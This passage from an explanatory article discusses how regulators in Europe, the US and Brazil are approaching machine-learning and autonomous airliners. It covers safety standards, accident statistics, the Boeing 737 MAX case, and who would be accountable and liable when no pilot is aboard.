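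EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. Industry groups are writing a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that companies could use to show compliance. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), engineers following the standard first design and validate the learned model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will fly. The standard builds on DO-178C, so engineers would still follow that older process for the ordinary software around the network.

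Compared with EASA, the FAA relies more on existing rules. Its roadmap recommends using them for AI wherever they are adequate, and gaining experience with low-risk functions before moving to critical ones. EASA's proposal introduces new requirements that do not depend on a particular technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA makes no prediction.

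Brazil has gone furthest in approving a real product. In December 2025, its aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for aircraft systems that use machine learning when it approved Embraer's runway-overrun alerts. A special condition sets extra requirements for a feature the normal rules didn't anticipate. ANAC classed Embraer's system as Level 1 because it can only warn the pilots.

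The alerts were a relatively easy case for a neural network. ANAC reports that the networks save memory and processing power, which suggests that they are a fast substitute for conventional calculations. If so, engineers can compare a network's answers with the correct ones throughout its range. No formula can determine whether a dark shape on a runway is a truck, so approval of the alerts does little to show how a regulator would approve a network meant to detect one.

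### The FAA's proposal for automatic take-off

Even fixed-rule software can require new safety requirements when it takes over a pilot's task. On 27 October 2026, the FAA published draft special conditions for Embraer's automatic take-off system. The existing rules assume that a pilot lifts the nose, and they allow for differences in technique. The draft instead covers sensor errors and system tolerances, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*.

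With both engines working, the largest expected error in the speed at which the system lifts the nose could lengthen the take-off by no more than 1 per cent of the distance in the flight manual. If an engine failed, the error could not lengthen the take-off beyond the published distance.

For a take-off distance of 1,500 metres, 1 per cent is 15 metres, which an aircraft at 130 knots covers in a little over a fifth of a second. If it is gaining 3 knots every second, it gains about two-thirds of a knot in that time, so a speed reading one knot too low could make the system act too late. The extra speed would help the aircraft climb and recover part of the distance, but the limit is still strict enough that small sensor errors matter.

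Embraer would also have to show that the system is safe at different weights, temperatures and airport elevations, and with one engine not working, according to UA.News' *FAA proposes requirements for Embraer E195-E2 automatic takeoff system* (2026). Brazil issued its own special condition for the same problem in September 2026, before it certified the system. UA.News reports that Brazil's version can also apply to other aircraft.

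The FAA could write fairly narrow conditions because the pilots still steer, monitor the take-off and take over after a fault. Even so, the conditions were still a draft almost five years after Embraer applied in December 2021. A pilotless airliner would need new conditions for every task that the rules leave to a pilot, from braking on a wet runway to deciding whether a smell in the cabin is smoke.

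Writing special conditions one at a time would be slow. In June 2026, the FAA proposed a broader update of airliner certification that would reduce the need for them. The U.S. Department of Transportation expects the update to save time and money while maintaining or increasing safety. Revising rules for familiar equipment would still be easier than deciding in general what should replace a pilot.

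### Is "as safe as today" the right standard?

Regulators generally want new technology to be at least as safe as what it replaces. EASA writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and its study of smaller crews used today's cockpit as the baseline. This is a sensible minimum, because most passengers cannot judge the risk and would gain little from accepting more. But today's level of safety could mean either the limits for each system or the accident rate of the whole fleet, and the two require different evidence.

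Limits for each system are easier to apply than an accident rate before an aircraft enters service, but they don't cover everything that pilots do. An aircraft whose equipment met every limit could still misinterpret a clearance or select a closed airport. The accident rate counts accidents caused by such mistakes, but nobody knows the rate until the aircraft has flown for years.

Holbrook's figures give 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures, or about 1.6 per million. By the same statistics as before, a pilotless fleet would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident to show that it was no less safe than today's jets. A fleet exactly as safe as today's would average three accidents in that many flights, so it would probably fail the test. If its true accident rate were half of today's, showing that it was no less safe would typically take about 7.5 million flights, with about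 six accidents. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making 1,500 flights a year, would take ten years to fly that many.

Some supporters of autonomy would argue that demanding so much proof leads to avoidable deaths. If pilotless aircraft would halve the accident rate, each year of delay would allow about 19 avoidable accidents at the rate in Holbrook's data. Regulators also hold equipment to a stricter test than pilots, since they limit how often equipment may fail but set no such limit for crews. Both points are fair, but the first depends on a safety improvement that the manufacturer has to prove. Pilots also have a record of many millions of flights, while pilotless airliners have none.

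The comparison should also account for new automation that could make piloted aircraft safer. Suppose today's airliners have ten accidents in a given number of flights, and new automation would reduce this to five with pilots aboard and eight without them. The pilotless version would be safer than today's aircraft, but it would have three more accidents than if the pilots had stayed. The fairer test is therefore whether a pilotless aircraft is as safe as the same aircraft with two pilots and the same new equipment.

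The total number of accidents can also grow even if the accident rate per flight does not. If autonomy let airports handle 10 per cent more flights at the same accident rate, there would be 10 per cent more accidents. Collisions could increase faster, because the number of possible pairs of aircraft grows roughly with the square of the traffic, so 10 per cent more aircraft make about 21 per cent more pairs. An airport that used pilotless aircraft to increase its traffic would need a lower accident rate per flight to keep the number of accidents the same.

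The FAA accepts more risk for experimental flights and small drones than for scheduled passenger flights, and it wants companies to gain experience where the consequences of failure are smaller. This favours starting with cargo. A pilotless freighter puts few people at risk away from busy airports, but at a hub it would share runways with airliners carrying hundreds of people, so it would have to meet the same standard for avoiding collisions as they do.

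## Who is accountable when no pilot is aboard?

A pilot can be accountable for a flight in four senses. The pilot has the authority to decide, must explain those decisions afterwards, may owe money to victims, and may be blamed or punished. These responsibilities can fall on different people, and removing the pilot would affect each responsibility differently.

| | Who carries it today | Who could carry it on a pilotless flight |
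|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide in flight | The pilot in command | A remote pilot, or nobody at the moment of the decision |
| Duty to explain afterwards | The pilot, the airline and the maker | The remote pilot, the airline and, above all, the maker |
| Legal liability to victims | Mainly the airline, the maker and their insurers | Mostly the same companies |
| Blame or punishment | Often the pilot, sometimes a controller, a manager or a company | The remote pilot, a controller, a manager or a company |

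Pilots hold nearly all the authority over a flight, and they share the duty to explain an accident and the blame for it. They bear very little of the financial liability, because no pilot could pay for a crashed airliner and victims claim against the companies. A pilot aboard could also die in a crash along with the passengers, while a remote pilot risks their career but not their life.

### Authority and explanation

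In the United States, the pilot's authority comes from 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if the agency requests one. On airline flights, the captain is also responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

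The rule doesn't require the pilot in command to be aboard, so a remote pilot can hold the title, as one did on Joby's flight across the United States. The title means little, though, if the link fails on the final approach, because the remote pilot still has final authority over an aircraft that can't receive commands. If the aircraft then lands without a clearance because it is short of fuel, the remote pilot can report what happened, but probably only the company that wrote the software can explain why it landed.

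Aviation tries to keep accident investigations separate from decisions about blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, as MD80.it's *L'ICAO rafforza il global framework for accident investigations* (2026) reports. American courts cannot admit the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in a claim for damages.

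An amendment to Annex 13 that takes effect in November 2028 makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. With no crew to interview, they would need the aircraft's software, its training data and the maker's test results.

### Permission to fly without a pilot

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special authorisation. It covers both remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. A pilotless flight from Frankfurt to Madrid would therefore need special authorisation from France and Spain, as well as approval in Germany.

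In April 2024, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) announced that its Council had adopted Part IV of Annex 6, which sets standards for international operations by remotely piloted aircraft. Together with earlier standards, it requires a licence for the remote pilot, an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft and a certificate for the operator. Countries then put the standards into national law. For example, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) has sections on the duties of the remote pilot-in-command and on recorders.

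The date when the international standards will apply is uncertain. *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, an article in ICAO's magazine *Uniting Aviation*, gives 26 November 2026. But Diotalevi (2026) writes in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the date to November 2030. The decision rests with the ICAO Council.

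Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on the panel that developed the standards, warns that data link delays may require larger separation minima for remotely piloted aircraft, especially around airports. Larger minima would reduce the landing rate at a congested hub.

The standards are written for aircraft that somebody flies remotely. If an aircraft were fully autonomous, nobody would hold the remote pilot's licence or carry out the remote pilot's duties.

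In 2015, a paper for ICAO's Legal Committee argued that taking the pilot off the aircraft justified re-examining parts of international air law. In 2025, another paper asked ICAO's Assembly for a study group on liability in autonomous aviation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that this request led to no new item in ICAO's legal work programme, and it sees no sign that ICAO will pursue the matter before the next ordinary Assembly in 2028. However, ICAO's *LC40 documentation* lists the broader subject of pilotless aircraft on the Legal Committee's agenda for October 2026.

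### Who pays the victims?

On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline liable if a passenger dies or suffers bodily injury in an accident on board. The airline generally has to pay proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000), even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay losses above that limit unless it proves that neither it nor its servants or agents were negligent, or that somebody else's negligence was the only cause.

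None of this depends on having a pilot, so the Convention could cover a pilotless flight. But removing the crew could make the airline's defence easier. Today, a passenger can argue that the pilots, who are the airline's servants, should have noticed the danger. Software is not a servant, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a software error as the airline's negligence. The airline could argue that it had bought an approved aircraft, maintained it and staffed the control room properly. If the court agreed, a passenger with losses of 400,000 special drawing rights would get 151,880 from the airline and have to claim the other 248,120 elsewhere, probably from the maker.

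In the European Union, claims against the maker are becoming easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Several provisions would help the victims of a pilotless aircraft:

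- If the claim is plausible, the maker has to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut this.
- The maker remains liable for defects in software updates that it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
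- A mistake by someone else, such as a controller, does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.

The directive fits aircraft less well in other ways. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, but airliners often fly for 25 years. If a maker sold an aircraft in 2030 and it crashed in 2042, the victims might have no claim under the directive unless somebody had substantially modified the aircraft. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The maker of a neural network that failed in an unforeseen way could find this defence attractive.

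The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't determine who pays. Most of it doesn't apply directly to certified aircraft, which have their own legislation. But when the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI in safety components, it has to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and effective human oversight. The rules that EASA began drafting in 2025 will eventually have to define effective oversight for cases where the overseer is on the ground.

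### The moral crumple zone

The people blamed for an accident are often not those who pay for the damage. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that this person barely controlled. She compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that attention to the pilots' errors on Air France 447 obscured the role of the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand.

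A remote supervisor might be held accountable much as the safety driver of a self-driving car was. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had recently cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one, and people are poor at watching automation that usually works.

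Elish identifies a tendency, so the operator may still be at fault in a particular case. Applying the idea fairly requires asking what the operator knew and could have done.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

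Pilots did not know about any of this, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of their manuals and the FAA had agreed. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training thought MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, but Boeing had extended it to lower speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The company also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

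On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The captain had countered MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and landed safely.

Boeing then reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor, and a few days later told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died in the crash.

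After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said that the crews had not completely followed procedures. This was an example of the moral crumple zone, but his claim had some basis. Indonesian investigators listed the crew's coordination among nine factors that contributed to the first crash. The NTSB agreed with Ethiopian investigators that MCAS was to blame for the second, but objected that they had said too little about how the crew performed.

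The courts and regulators dealt mainly with others:

| Party | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge; accepted liability for compensating the families of Ethiopian victims |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot | Stood trial for fraud; a jury acquitted him in 2022 |
| Boeing's chief executive | Lost his job; paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors |
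| FAA | Faced severe criticism from a congressional committee; Congress tightened the law on certification |
| The workshop that repaired Lion Air's faulty sensor | Lost its FAA certificate |

About 70 per cent of Boeing's 2021 settlement went to airlines, 20 per cent went to victims' families, and only the remaining 10 per cent, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but made another deal with the company. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 over many families' objections. The FAA was unlikely to have to compensate anyone, because American law largely protects it from claims over how it certifies aircraft.

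In the end, the pilots did not bear the legal responsibility. Boeing paid, although no individual went to prison. Elish's idea explains the early reaction better than the outcome. But that reaction helped keep the aircraft flying for more than four months between the crashes, on the assumption that informed pilots could cope. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. Regulators who rely too much on the operator may leave a dangerous design in service.

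### A mistaken clearance

Suppose that in 2035 a pilotless airliner arrives at a European hub on an international flight. A controller sends an inspection vehicle onto the runway, forgets about it, and clears the aircraft to land, a mistake much like the one at LaGuardia. The aircraft follows the clearance. The vehicle appears in the camera image 14 seconds before the collision, but the software identifies it as an obstacle only four seconds before, too late to avoid it. The remote pilot is supervising three aircraft and is arranging a diversion for one of the others. The vehicle's driver dies and several passengers suffer serious injuries.

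| Party | Case against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | It is liable to passengers, and three aircraft were too many for one supervisor | Above the Convention's threshold, nobody at the airline was negligent |
| Maker | A safe aircraft would have identified the vehicle sooner | The camera performed as well as anyone was entitled to expect |
| Remote pilot | The vehicle was visible on the screen for ten seconds before the alert | Another aircraft needed attention |
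| Airport | It could have fitted the vehicle with a transponder or installed a better warning system | The driver had permission to be on the runway |
| Air traffic service | The controller cleared an aircraft to land on an occupied runway | The aircraft should have provided a second check |

The passengers would start by claiming against the airline, because they would not have to prove fault for the first part of their losses. The airline could then try to recover its payments from the air traffic service or the maker.

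The driver was not a passenger, so the Montreal Convention would not cover the family's claims. They could claim against the air traffic service under national law and against the maker under the EU directive. In many countries, they could also claim against the airline as the aircraft's operator. Suppose their losses are €1 million, and a court finds the air traffic service 50 per cent responsible, the maker 30 per cent and the airline 20 per cent. If the aircraft was defective, the maker might have to pay the family the full €1 million, then try to recover €700,000 from the other two. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the airport could not claim under it for the wrecked vehicle.

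In the United States, the family would normally sue the federal government for the controller's negligence, not the controller personally. The controller could still face blame. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, while a single controller at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide was on duty handling the traffic. A bereaved father killed him in 2004. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees, three of them managers, over the collision.

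The remote pilot is the most likely moral crumple zone in this example. A recording would show the vehicle on the screen for ten seconds while the pilot did nothing, but the airline had assigned one person to watch three aircraft. The pilot should be accountable for ignoring a clear alert that arrived in time, but it would be unfair to blame them for missing a vehicle that the software had also failed to identify.

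Breaches of the rules of the air may be harder to punish if there is no remote pilot. Under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, countries undertake to prosecute people who break those rules. Centre for Aviation's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that ICAO already finds enforcement "inconsistent". ICAO's Legal Committee wants to make clear that countries can use administrative penalties, civil actions or education as well as criminal prosecution. Administrative penalties would be the easiest of these to apply to a company whose software broke a rule.

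Liability could also affect capacity. If a manufacturer has to pay for collisions but not for unnecessary go-arounds, it has a reason to make its aircraft's software cautious. Each unnecessary go-around uses up a landing slot, and the manufacturer would not pay for that lost slot unless its contracts with airlines or airports required it to.

### Would recorded decisions make accountability clearer?

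Supporters of autonomy can reply that software would be easier to hold to account than a pilot. Investigators still have to guess why the first officer of Air France 447 kept pulling back on the sidestick. With a pilotless aircraft, they could rerun the same version of the software on the recorded data to see whether it made the same choice. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the vehicle's colour, to find out what would have made the aircraft go around.

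This would require a recorder with much more storage than today's, but the amount of data is manageable. A camera that takes ten images a second, each of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at three bytes a pixel, produces 360 megabytes a second before compression. The last two minutes of a flight would take up 43 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A full two-hour flight would take up 2.6 terabytes.

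The reply is convincing on the duty to explain if regulators require the recordings and investigators can run the software without depending on the maker. Otherwise, the company with the most to lose would control the explanation. The EU directive lets courts order disclosure, but they must also consider the maker's trade secrets.

Knowing what the software did would not settle who should answer for it. The flight recorders from the 737 MAX showed fairly quickly that MCAS had pushed the nose down, yet the criminal case against Boeing did not end until seven years after the first crash. It was harder to establish who had known about the design, who had approved it and what they had told the FAA, and the answers came largely from emails, messages and internal documents. For a pilotless aircraft, the important decision might be the confidence threshold for breaking off a landing, which an engineer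 chose years before the accident. Investigators would need a record of that choice and of who accepted the risk.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a named company is responsible for ensuring it drives safely and legally. Aviation law could similarly make the manufacturer responsible for any choice the aircraft made that the remote pilot had no time to review. The airline would be responsible for how many aircraft it assigned to each remote pilot, and the remote pilot for the remaining decisions.
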